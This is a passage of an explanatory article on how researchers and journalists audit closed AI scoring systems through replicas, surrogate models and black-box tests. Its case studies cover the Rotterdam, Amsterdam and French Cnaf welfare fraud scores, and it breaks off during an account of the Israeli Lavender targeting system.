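# Reconstructing opaque deployed AI systems so that outsiders can study them

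## How outsiders study an AI system they cannot open

Many organisations use AI systems to score, rank, target or advise people, and keep those systems closed. A welfare office ranks claimants by their supposed risk of fraud, a judge sees a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a ride-hailing company sets drivers' pay by software. The people affected see at most the result. Researchers and journalists study such systems by rebuilding them from whatever they can learn about their construction, training a second model to imitate them, or changing the inputs and recording the outputs. The deployed system they are trying to understand is called the target system.

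These methods come from social science and journalism. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies, field experiments meant to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, "Emily" or "Lakisha", and compared the responses. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed similar studies of internet platforms. Journalists had already begun such work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a report by Nicholas Diakopoulos, describes how The Wall Street Journal simulated online shoppers in different places and found that the office-supply chain Staples varied its prices, mostly according to the distance to a rival's store. In 2012, the newsroom ProPublica gathered thousands of emails from Barack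 Obama's re-election campaign and surveyed their recipients to work out how the campaign tailored its messages. There was eventually enough work of this kind for a systematic literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021).

### Why the systems are closed, and what stays hidden

Trade secrecy is a core obstacle because a company that has paid for a model does not want competitors to have it. In the United States, an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act also lets federal agencies refuse requests for third-party software in their systems. The agencies may not know much more than the public does. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of a 23-question form that asks vendors to describe their AI products, lists claims of corporate secrecy among the barriers that keep governments from understanding the systems they deploy. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe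 in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that AI companies have become less open about their data and model designs as more of them compete, although some release models publicly.

Operators also cite security as a reason for secrecy. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), firms argue that publishing one system's source code may expose weaknesses in others. A related worry is that anyone who knows the rules of a ranking can write spam to suit them. The discussion site Reddit published most of its code but withheld one piece, which it called "vote fuzzing", so that automated accounts could not use the rest to attack the site. This argument has force where people can easily change what the system measures, such as the wording of a post, but is much weaker for inputs like age or place of birth.

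Intelligence and military systems are closed to outsiders because they are classified, and even a legal duty to disclose may reveal little. US law requires federal agencies to report on their data mining. In 2012 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that it had none, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked gave a conflicting picture of data mining at the National Security Agency.

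An AI system can be closed in several ways, because its operator can publish some parts and withhold others. The code sets out the steps of a calculation. The model consists of numbers, called weights, that training produced, and the training data are the records from which it learned. The settings include thresholds, such as the score above which the system flags a person, and the prompts (written instructions) that an operator gives to a language model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined about 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had released, but the release left out weights, thresholds, experiment settings and prompts. Outsiders also cannot normally confirm that published code is the code that runs.

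Outsiders have no interface to test when a company runs a system only for its own staff. Such a system also does not generate the user reports, press coverage and competitors' analyses that a public product does, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out for the most advanced AI models. Outsiders may not know that the system exists.

It is even harder for outsiders to see what staff do with the output. Diakopoulos describes an IBM sales paper for software that social-service agencies use. In the paper's example, the software uses a shared address and phone number to link a would-be foster parent to a brother with a criminal conviction, and the paper concludes that the agency should not approve the applicant. Outsiders cannot tell from the code whether a real social worker would act on that link, overrule it or never look at it.

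### Three routes: replica, surrogate, black-box audit

A replica is a working or partial rebuild of the target. Building one requires information about how the target was made, which can come from source code, a model file, a list of inputs and their weights, technical documents, or testimony from people who built or used the system. Researchers assemble these parts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and run the result on real or invented cases. Because they control the replica, they can run it a million times and switch off one input to see what changes, which no operator would let them do with the live system. However, every assumption used to fill a gap also shapes the results.

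A surrogate is a model that researchers fit to match the target's outputs as closely as possible, without sharing its construction. Fitting one requires either recorded inputs and outputs or permission to query the target. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) showed in *Distill-and-Compare* how to do this from records alone. If S(x) is the target's score for person x and Ŝ(x) is the surrogate's, training minimises the average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))² over everyone in the data. They also trained a second model of the same readable type, on the same people, to predict actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If the surrogate attaches more risk to a characteristic than the outcome model does, the target may be overestimating that risk.

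Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose make-up they knew. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored stops, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else. In data from a Chicago police risk score, it assigned importance to the eight characteristics the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not. These are good results, but the test was fairly easy because the New York formula and the surrogate both work by adding up contributions. A surrogate does not always need training. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when an existing open language model can stand in for a closed one.

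A black-box audit tests the target system itself, using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor needs a way to submit inputs, or at least a collection of outputs and some knowledge of who received them. The auditor changes one input, holds the rest constant and compares the results. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into steps: choose the behaviour to measure, choose the input to vary, control for anything else that could affect both, and set a baseline for how much the outputs vary on their own.

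In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two automated TikTok accounts that behaved identically. On average, the videos in the two feeds had a hashtag overlap of only 10%. Without this baseline, an auditor who gave two accounts different habits and found little overlap between their feeds could not tell whether the habits caused the difference.

How outsiders can study a system usually depends on their access to it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that in-house teams have white-box access, meaning they can see inside a model, including its weights and intermediate values. Regulators and trusted outside auditors get some of this access. Independent researchers and ordinary users typically get only inputs and outputs, which some researchers consider insufficient for an audit. In other cases, auditors know part of the process. Panigutti and colleagues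 give the example of researchers who guessed the stages of Facebook's advertising system, bought their own advertisements, and checked whether the explanations Facebook showed users left out some of the targeting criteria.

### The usual forms of platform audit

For online platforms, most later lists of methods build on the one that Sandvig and colleagues drew up in 2014.

| Form | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
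|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code, or runs it on data | Behaviour also depends on data and settings outside the code |
| User survey or data donation | Asks users what they saw, or for copies of their records | Memory is unreliable, and the auditor controls nothing |
| Scraping | Sends repeated automated requests and stores what comes back | Shows patterns but seldom causes; may breach terms of use |
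| Sock-puppet audit | Runs invented accounts that differ in one respect | Scripted accounts do not behave like people |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people to carry out set tasks on the platform | Cost |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, added a separate entry for audits through an API, which a platform provides so that other programs can query it.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code is the best of these methods, because engineers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate by race, and a harmless-looking formula may do harm only when combined with particular data. Expert programmers who could read Reddit's ranking code still disagreed publicly about what it did, and some fed data into it and watched the results, in effect moving from a code audit to a replica. Auditors rarely have the option of reading the code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a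 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code, and that audit looked at open-source news apps.

### Fidelity and validity

An imitation is usually judged by its fidelity, which is how closely a replica or surrogate matches the target on a stated measure and a stated set of cases. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) writes fidelity as the average, over N people, of a measure L that compares the target's output B(x) with the imitation's output E(x). If L is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, fidelity is the share of people on whom the two agree.

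A finding is valid if what researchers saw in the replica, surrogate or test supports their claims about the target system in use. High fidelity helps, but it does not guarantee validity.

A replica can match its target well overall but poorly for the group being studied. Suppose a study examines how a fraud score treats a minority group that makes up 100 of 1,000 people. If the replica disagrees with the score on 50 people, all of them in that group, overall agreement is 95%, but agreement within the group is only 50%, which is no better than random guessing for a yes-or-no flag.

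How a replica's errors affect the study depends on their direction. Suppose the target flags 90 of the 900 majority members (10%) and 30 of the 100 minority members (30%), a gap of 20 percentage points, and the replica makes 50 errors, all about minority members. If in every error the replica flags someone the target does not, it flags 80% of the minority and shows a gap of 70 points, three and a half times the real one. If 25 errors are wrong flags and 25 are missed flags, the replica flags 30% of the minority and the gap is correct, even though the replica is wrong about half the people in that group. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting wrong flags as plus and missed flags as minus. The same replica could therefore support a claim about group rates but be useless for telling any one person why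 the target flagged them.

A simple imitation of a model can match it well on average but less well for disadvantaged groups. Balagopalan and colleagues trained such imitations of models on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. A study that reports only overall fidelity therefore omits fidelity for these groups, which matters most for a claim about discrimination.

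Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Log-odds are one of two further measures commonly used for such systems. They are the logarithm of the probability that an outcome occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 1.4 and 20% gives about −1.4. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add up the effects of separate inputs on this scale without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%.

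R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a surrogate's scores have an R² of 0.9 with the target's, a tenth of the variation remains unexplained. Researchers often compute R² as a squared correlation, as Chlenski and colleagues do. A constant shift doesn't affect this version, so a surrogate that scores everyone exactly ten points too high still has an R² of 1, though it would push many people over a cut-off.

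Two models can give similar outputs for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues found that language models that gave similar answers often differed in which parts of the text led them to those answers. A claim about why the target system behaves as it does therefore needs evidence beyond matching outputs.

### Four threats to a finding

Even careful work can fail if the evidence is missing part of the system, the test used the wrong population, the system has since changed, or several different models fit the same outputs.

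Missing parts of a system are easy to overlook when the data look complete. Michael Keller, then a reporter at The Daily Beast, wanted to know which sensitive words the iPhone's spelling correction would not correct. He first queried the phone's API with a large dictionary, but later noticed that the phone did correct some of the words the API had not when a person typed them. Something between the API and the screen altered the results, so his data accurately recorded the API's responses but not the corrections users saw. He had to start again with simulated iPhones and a script that typed like a human.

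The missing part may also be an input. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If the target uses a fact that the researchers lack, and that fact helps predict the outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model will tend to make their large errors on the same people. The test found this sign of a missing input in the public data on COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. It cannot detect a missing input that has no bearing on the outcome, which may be the kind an auditor most wants to find.

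A persistent problem with sock-puppet audits is that the test accounts may not represent the platform's users. Mosnar and colleagues had their TikTok accounts like videos and follow creators through the website, then used European data-protection law to request the platform's records of those accounts. The records matched the accounts' viewing history almost exactly but lacked most of their likes and follows. Ordinary accounts that used only the website showed the same gap, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Researchers who audit TikTok through the website could therefore conclude that liking a video has little effect when the platform may never have registered the like. TikTok also banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

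Drift is change in the deployed system, or in the people it is applied to, after the outsiders collected their evidence. Mosnar and colleagues repeated TikTok audits from several years before, one of them more than three and a half years old. The earlier studies had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, but in early 2025 watch time had the strongest effect. The overlap between the feeds of identical accounts was 35% in one of the old studies and 10% in the new one. TikTok probably changed its algorithm, but the videos on the platform and parts of the method had changed too. The earlier teams had not published the videos that their accounts received, so nobody can now separate these causes. Drift can even occur in the middle of a test, because companies constantly run experiments on their own sites. Diakopoulos suggests sending all the inputs at the same time when this seems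 likely.

The remaining threat is the hardest to remove, because more data of the same kind does not help. Tan and colleagues list several explanations for any one difference between their surrogate and their outcome model: the target may have been trained on few people of that kind, its designers may have kept it simple on purpose, or it may use an input that the researchers lack. Their records are consistent with all of these. ProPublica had the same problem when it studied campaign emails. Its reporters had the messages and the recipients' survey answers, and in one instance they reported that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election they learned that the campaign had actually used donation history, which was correlated with age and so predicted much the same emails.

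## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands and France, rebuilt from obtained code

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, gave each of roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated people with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had home visits during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and ran it themselves. Outsiders have rarely had such a complete replica of a government's AI system, so the case gives a good idea of how much a replica can establish.

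### Two years of requests and an accidental disclosure

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The journalists wanted the code that built a welfare model, the data that trained it and the finished model file. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also sent a list of the model's inputs, its own evaluations of the model and the handbook its data scientists used. It released the model file only after about a year of negotiation, when it faced possible court action.

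Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms showing how often each value of an input occurred. The journalists found the individual records behind the charts in the page's source code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake and asked the journalists to delete them. Lighthouse consulted privacy experts and lawyers, restricted access to the data and decided to keep it until publication, because European data-protection law has exemptions for journalism.

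Other requests for information have been less successful. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes requests by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster. Many agencies never answered. Some sent contracts that required the vendor to test the product, but when the centre asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or called them proprietary.

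### How the model calculated a score

Each of the 12,707 training records described one person the city had already investigated, and investigators had found a violation in about half of the cases, according to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city's label for a violation covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes, such as an error on a form.

The model used 315 inputs about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of the person's last relationship. Of these, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city's software converted any text in the comment field to 1 and a blank field to 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the comments fed into a risk score.

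Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person is a woman or has children, and each answer determines the next test. In this model, a person went through at most nine tests before reaching an end point, called a leaf, which held a number.

Training adds the trees one at a time. The first makes rough predictions, and the training program then fits a second tree to its errors. If the first tree gave young mothers lower scores than their records warranted, the second can add a little at the leaf that young mothers reach. Rotterdam's program continued until it had 500 trees. To score a new person, the model adds up the numbers from the leaves they reach in all 500 trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

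This makes the model hard to understand even with full access to it. For example, no single weight represents gender. A tree might separate men from women, then split the women by whether they have children and the men by their language skills, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. The journalists therefore had to experiment with the model to find out how it scored people.

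### Changing one characteristic at a time

The journalists began by comparing groups as they stood in the training data. They counted a person as high risk if their score was in the top 10%, the same cut-off that Rotterdam used in its own code. If d = 1 means that the model rates someone high risk, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men, the groups have equal rates when

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0).

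This is called statistical parity. A gap between the two rates does not show that the model uses gender, because women and men in the data may also differ in age, language or family situation.

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data. They set everyone to male in one copy and to female in the other, left the other inputs unchanged and scored both. Since the same people appear in both copies, any difference in their scores comes from the gender input. They did the same for the other characteristics, but took some precautions to avoid creating impossible people. For instance, a parent must have at least one child, so they changed those two inputs together. They found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data.

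| Characteristic | Comparing groups as they stood | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's average score was 0.01 higher | Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents exceeded the cut-off at almost 1.7 times the overall rate | With everyone given one child, 1.09 times the overall rate |
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed were almost twice as likely to exceed the cut-off | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days earlier |

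Most of the difference in scores between parents and other people came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, being a woman itself raised the score, but other differences between the women and men in the data partly offset this. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found women 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the cut-off.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 of the model's inputs concerned it, and when the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the cut-off as people with strong Dutch. Turkish speakers, however, were under-represented among the high scores. The model did not use race, ethnicity or place of birth, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. About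 half the people in the data had the code 0 for the language they spoke, and Rotterdam told the journalists it did not know what the code meant. The city agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing it alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data contained very little evidence for this pattern, since it included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

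The journalists also changed several characteristics together. When they changed everyone in the data to a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to exceed the cut-off as when they changed everyone to a single Dutch man. WIRED gave the example of a typical 30-year-old man who ranked 16,815th of 30,000, where a higher number meant a higher risk. Changing the man to a woman raised the ranking by 4,542 places. Adding two children, the end of a long relationship and trouble paying bills then put the profile in the 10% with the highest risk.

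These rankings are approximate because Lighthouse did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients. Instead, it generated 30,000 random scores with the average and spread that the city had supplied, and ranked the invented people among them. How many places each change moves a person also depends on the order of the changes, because the decision trees combine characteristics.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the set of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. But that same year Richard Moti, a city councillor, said that neither the model's inputs nor its outputs were biased. The city's code contained a script to check whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. Officials told the journalists that they had never run it, though they had run similar tests.

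### What the Rotterdam replica could not show

The journalists ran the city's own model file, so they could be sure of the score it gave any particular record. They were less sure how the model had treated Rotterdam's welfare recipients as a whole, because they had only the training records. The people in those records tended to score higher than the wider population, and about half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients.

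This affects the size of the results more than their direction. In the copy of the data where everyone was a migrant mother, more than 26% of people exceeded the cut-off. When the journalists used a lower cut-off, estimated for the city's real population, nearly 50% did.

They also repeated their tests on artificial records they generated to resemble the training data. Most results were similar, but in the simple comparison by gender, men were now slightly more likely than women to exceed the cut-off. When they changed only the gender input, being a woman still clearly raised the score. This check therefore still supports the claim that the model penalised women for being women, but the claim that it flagged more women than men is less certain. The artificial records imitated the unusual mix of people in the training data, so they could not correct for it.

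The accidental disclosure also left out the labels that recorded who had broken a rule, and Rotterdam declined to provide results by group. The journalists could therefore show that parents got higher scores, but not whether parents had broken the rules more often or whether the model wrongly flagged more of them. Even the labels would not have settled this, because they depended on how the city chose whom to investigate. It had chosen some people at random, others after anonymous tips and others through themed checks, such as one on all the men in a postcode. If tips uncover more violations and women are more often the subject of tips, the model will associate women with violations even if they break the rules no more often than men.

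The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's figure refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, because the model would then have raised that share from about 21% to about 32%, though roughly two out of three people it selected would still have done nothing wrong.

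Some of the findings may not apply to the whole period, because Rotterdam retrained the model every year and the journalists had the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of that version's inputs were also in the 2017–2018 version. A high score did not always lead to an investigation. The highest-scoring tenth of recipients would be about 3,000 people, but the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers.

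### A spreadsheet and a city that cooperated

A simpler Dutch score, the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), was much easier to rebuild. It consisted of a spreadsheet and a script, and more than a hundred municipalities used it for about two decades. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how the newsroom obtained it through information requests and turned it into an interactive tool that lets anyone enter a person's details and see the score. Its risk indicators included level of education, working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood, and no outside body had ever validated the calculation.

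The rebuild reproduces the arithmetic, but municipal staff decided what to enter, and some entries, such as whether someone lived in a "risk neighbourhood", required judgement. One recipient, Tamara, filled in the scorecard and got a high score, partly because of her debts. Her treatment by the municipality closely matched its procedure for high scores, but the journalists could not confirm what officials had entered about her.

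Use of the scorecard was supposed to end in 2020. Internal emails show that officials were worried about how it would look after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had pursued parents who received benefits. The reporters found that some municipalities were still using another program, DPS-Matrix, whose developers confirmed that it made the same calculation as the scorecard. After the reporters asked for comment, four municipalities said they would stop using DPS-Matrix.

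Amsterdam gave the journalists the outcomes that Rotterdam had withheld. The city was developing a model to flag welfare applications for closer review, and it immediately complied with a 2023 request for documents and code. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model had only 15 inputs, and none of them directly recorded gender or ethnic background. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them. For each group, the city returned only the number of people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed over and wrongly passed over.

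The journalists used these totals to calculate error rates, and which group fared worse depended on the rate. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the original model flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.9% of those with it. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.6% of Dutch nationals and 33.3% of the others. Researchers cannot detect such a conflict from flagging rates alone, which are all the Rotterdam study had.

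Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group. In a trial without consequences for applicants, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The city reweighted the training records to counteract this, and the gap almost disappeared in a new test.

The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it in November. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

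Amsterdam had the real model and recent outcomes, but its test still failed to predict how the model would treat people a few months later. An outsider with a perfect copy of the model would have made the same mistake. The journalists also had to trust the city's totals. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the totals, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### France's old code and invented households

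France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has used a risk score since 2010 to help its local offices decide which files to check. Those offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, which include 32 million people. In late 2022 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the campaign group Changer de Cap persuaded France's commission on access to administrative documents that Cnaf should release old versions of the code. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* includes the two versions the group obtained and a technical analysis.

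The newspaper Le Monde asked for the code in June 2023 and worked with Lighthouse to analyse it. Cnaf sent the old versions in full, but replaced most input names in the version then in use with labels such as "variable_1". It left ten names visible, perhaps by accident. The full code of a working version became available only in 2026.

| Version | Period of use | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
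| First | 2010–2014 | Full code |
| Second | From 2014 to 2018 or 2020 (sources differ) | Full code, with 33 inputs |
| "2018 model" | Until January 2026 | Code with most input names hidden |
| "2025 model" | Since January 2026 | Full code, with two sets of inputs and their weights |

All of these are logistic regressions, which are much easier to read than Rotterdam's trees. Each answer about a household has a fixed weight, called a coefficient. The program adds up the coefficients to get a total z, which is the log-odds of the outcome that the model predicts, and converts it to a score:

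score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A coefficient's effect on the score depends on what the score was before. Adding 0.4 to the total raises a score of 0.50 to about 0.60, but a score of 0.90 only to about 0.93.

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains how the journalists used the second version. They had no household records, so they invented profiles. For example, to represent a struggling parent, they set the inputs for children and low income and left the rest unset. They then found the lowest and highest totals that the other inputs could produce and averaged the score across that range. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66.

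The coefficients are certain because they are in the code, but the profile averages are much rougher. The method gives every total between the two extremes equal weight, although few real households are likely to be near either end. The journalists also didn't know which characteristics tend to occur together. For example, a parent with a child aged 12 to 18 gets a higher score because of the child, but is probably over 34, which lowers the score.

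The journalists also estimated the cut-off score for a check, which probably varies by region because local offices carry out the checks. They chose 0.6 because 89% of the people Cnaf had flagged scored at least that much. But people who score above 0.6 are not necessarily flagged, and the 89% figure seems to come from the later model, whose code Cnaf had redacted.

Some results needed no assumptions about households. One concerned the time since a recipient last emailed the agency, which was an input to the model. An email within the past two months lowered the score, one sent three to four months ago raised it, and after five months the score fell again. The timing could move a recipient's score from 0.52 to above 0.6.

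Cnaf did not answer the journalists' detailed questions. It said in a statement that the model sorted files by complexity, and that the agency had chosen the inputs on statistical grounds and "without discriminatory intent". Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. Cnaf also pointed out that some checks benefit recipients. According to its figures for more than 700,000 checks since 2019, 35% of the households had to repay money, while in 17% of cases the agency owed them money.

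### The code Cnaf released in January 2026

Cnaf published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026 and, unlike X in its release, included the weights. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the system consists of two logistic regressions because France has begun to fill in part of recipients' income declarations automatically. One, with 17 inputs, covers the months before this change, and the other, with 11, covers the months after it. The program calculates both scores and combines them. The models are designed to identify households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

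Cnaf says it excluded nationality, gender, address and place of residence to reduce the risk of discrimination. It also left out earlier checks and disputes, and data on behaviour such as logins and contacts with the agency, so the odd effect of emails in the old code no longer exists. The recipient's age, divorce and disability benefits are not separate inputs either, although the total amount of benefits is. Cnaf kept information on recipients' economic situation, which it considers unavoidable.

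The published weights show that this information still counts against many people with low incomes. *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026), a court brief for organisations suing Cnaf, lists the weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of a coefficient, and it is the factor by which an input multiplies the odds.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio before automatic declarations | Odds ratio after |
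|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| More than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a benefit for low earners | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income benefit | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose the newer model gives a household a 10% risk. An otherwise identical household that had a child over 19 and received more than €250 of *prime d'activité* would have odds about 5.5 times as high (2.1 × 2.6), or a risk of about 38%. The old and new weights are hard to compare one by one because the categories have changed, but low income, older children and benefits for low earners raise the score in both models.

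Cnaf argues that the score plays a small part in its work. Files chosen with the algorithm made up less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 6.5% of the 2.5 million that staff carried out on documents or in person. The 31.5 million include automatic comparisons of data with other public services, which most recipients would hardly notice. Lighthouse Reports found in 2023 that a high score was the reason for nearly seven in ten of the most intrusive investigations, which can include unannounced home visits.

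The agency also says that a person always decides whether to carry out a check. But according to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting of its ethics committee, quoted in the brief, staff see the files in order of score and check almost all of those in the top 1%.

### Cnaf's internal study and the court case

The released code does not show how many people in each group get high scores, since that depends on data about real households, which Cnaf has. In October 2025 its statistics department completed an internal study in which it applied both the 2018 model and the new one to all 2024 recipients. It compared the households with the top 5% of scores to recipients as a whole.

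According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the groups over-represented among the high scores under both models included single parents (particularly single women), households with children, and people with low incomes or no job. Couples with at least one foreign partner and households with a member from outside the European Union were also over-represented, even though nationality is not an input to the new model. The brief does not give the size of these differences.

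Cnaf told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. The plaintiffs reply that it covered every recipient, so an unlucky sample cannot explain the results. One weakness is that the study looked at the top 5%, while score-based checks reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021. The plaintiffs think the differences are very unlikely to disappear in this smaller group. They are probably right, but the differences could well be larger or smaller there.

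In its reply to the court, Cnaf wrote that low-income households get more attention because of the way the targeting works, and that random selection would also put unequal pressure on some groups. It told its ethics committee that it looks for overpayments in particular because recipients or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments themselves, but only 40% of overpayments, according to the published minutes (Cnaf, 2025). At the November meeting, participants noted that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid because the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models (Cnaf, 2025).

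The case began on 15 October 2024, when 15 organisations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to a filing from ANAS, a social workers' association and one of the plaintiffs, they asked the court to overturn Cnaf's refusal to stop using the algorithm. They argue that the score discriminates directly, because it uses characteristics such as family situation to single people out for checks. Cnaf replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits, but the plaintiffs say that this is different from using it to decide whom to investigate.

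The two sides also disagree about whether the score itself is an automated decision under European data-protection law, which restricts such decisions. The plaintiffs rely on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision. Cnaf maintains that calculating the score is not such a decision.

The plaintiffs are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when the 2018 model was in use. Outsiders now have the full code of the versions before and after that model, but at the end of January 2026 the plaintiffs still did not have its inputs and weights, which La Quadrature du Net had requested again on 28 January. As a fallback, the plaintiffs asked the court to end the use of the algorithm from 1 January 2026 on the basis of the new code.

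Ten more organisations joined the case in January, bringing the total to 25. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that France's human-rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, had backed the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. The group wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. It expected written arguments to close at the end of January and a hearing to follow in the spring. No ruling seems to have been reported since. In May 2026, Cnaf still described the new algorithm as more effective and subject to stronger ethical rules.

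## Lavender and Maven: military targeting systems known from testimony and demonstrations

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The US military uses the Maven Smart System to find and strike targets. No outsider is known to have had the chance to run either system, as journalists could with the city of Rotterdam's model. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and most of what they know about Maven comes from the Pentagon and from Palantir, which builds the software. Anyone who studies these systems has to start by deciding which claims from each source to believe.

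### What six officers said about Lavender

The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. It draws on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand experience of using AI to choose targets.

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics known members share, and looks for those characteristics in everyone else. People rated above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 of them.

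In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence about each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind, which made the list far too long to check by hand.

At first, staff used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, they checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and concluded that it had identified 90% of them correctly. From then on, the army expected officers to treat its output much like an order. For junior targets, they only had to check that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women. An officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of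 approval".

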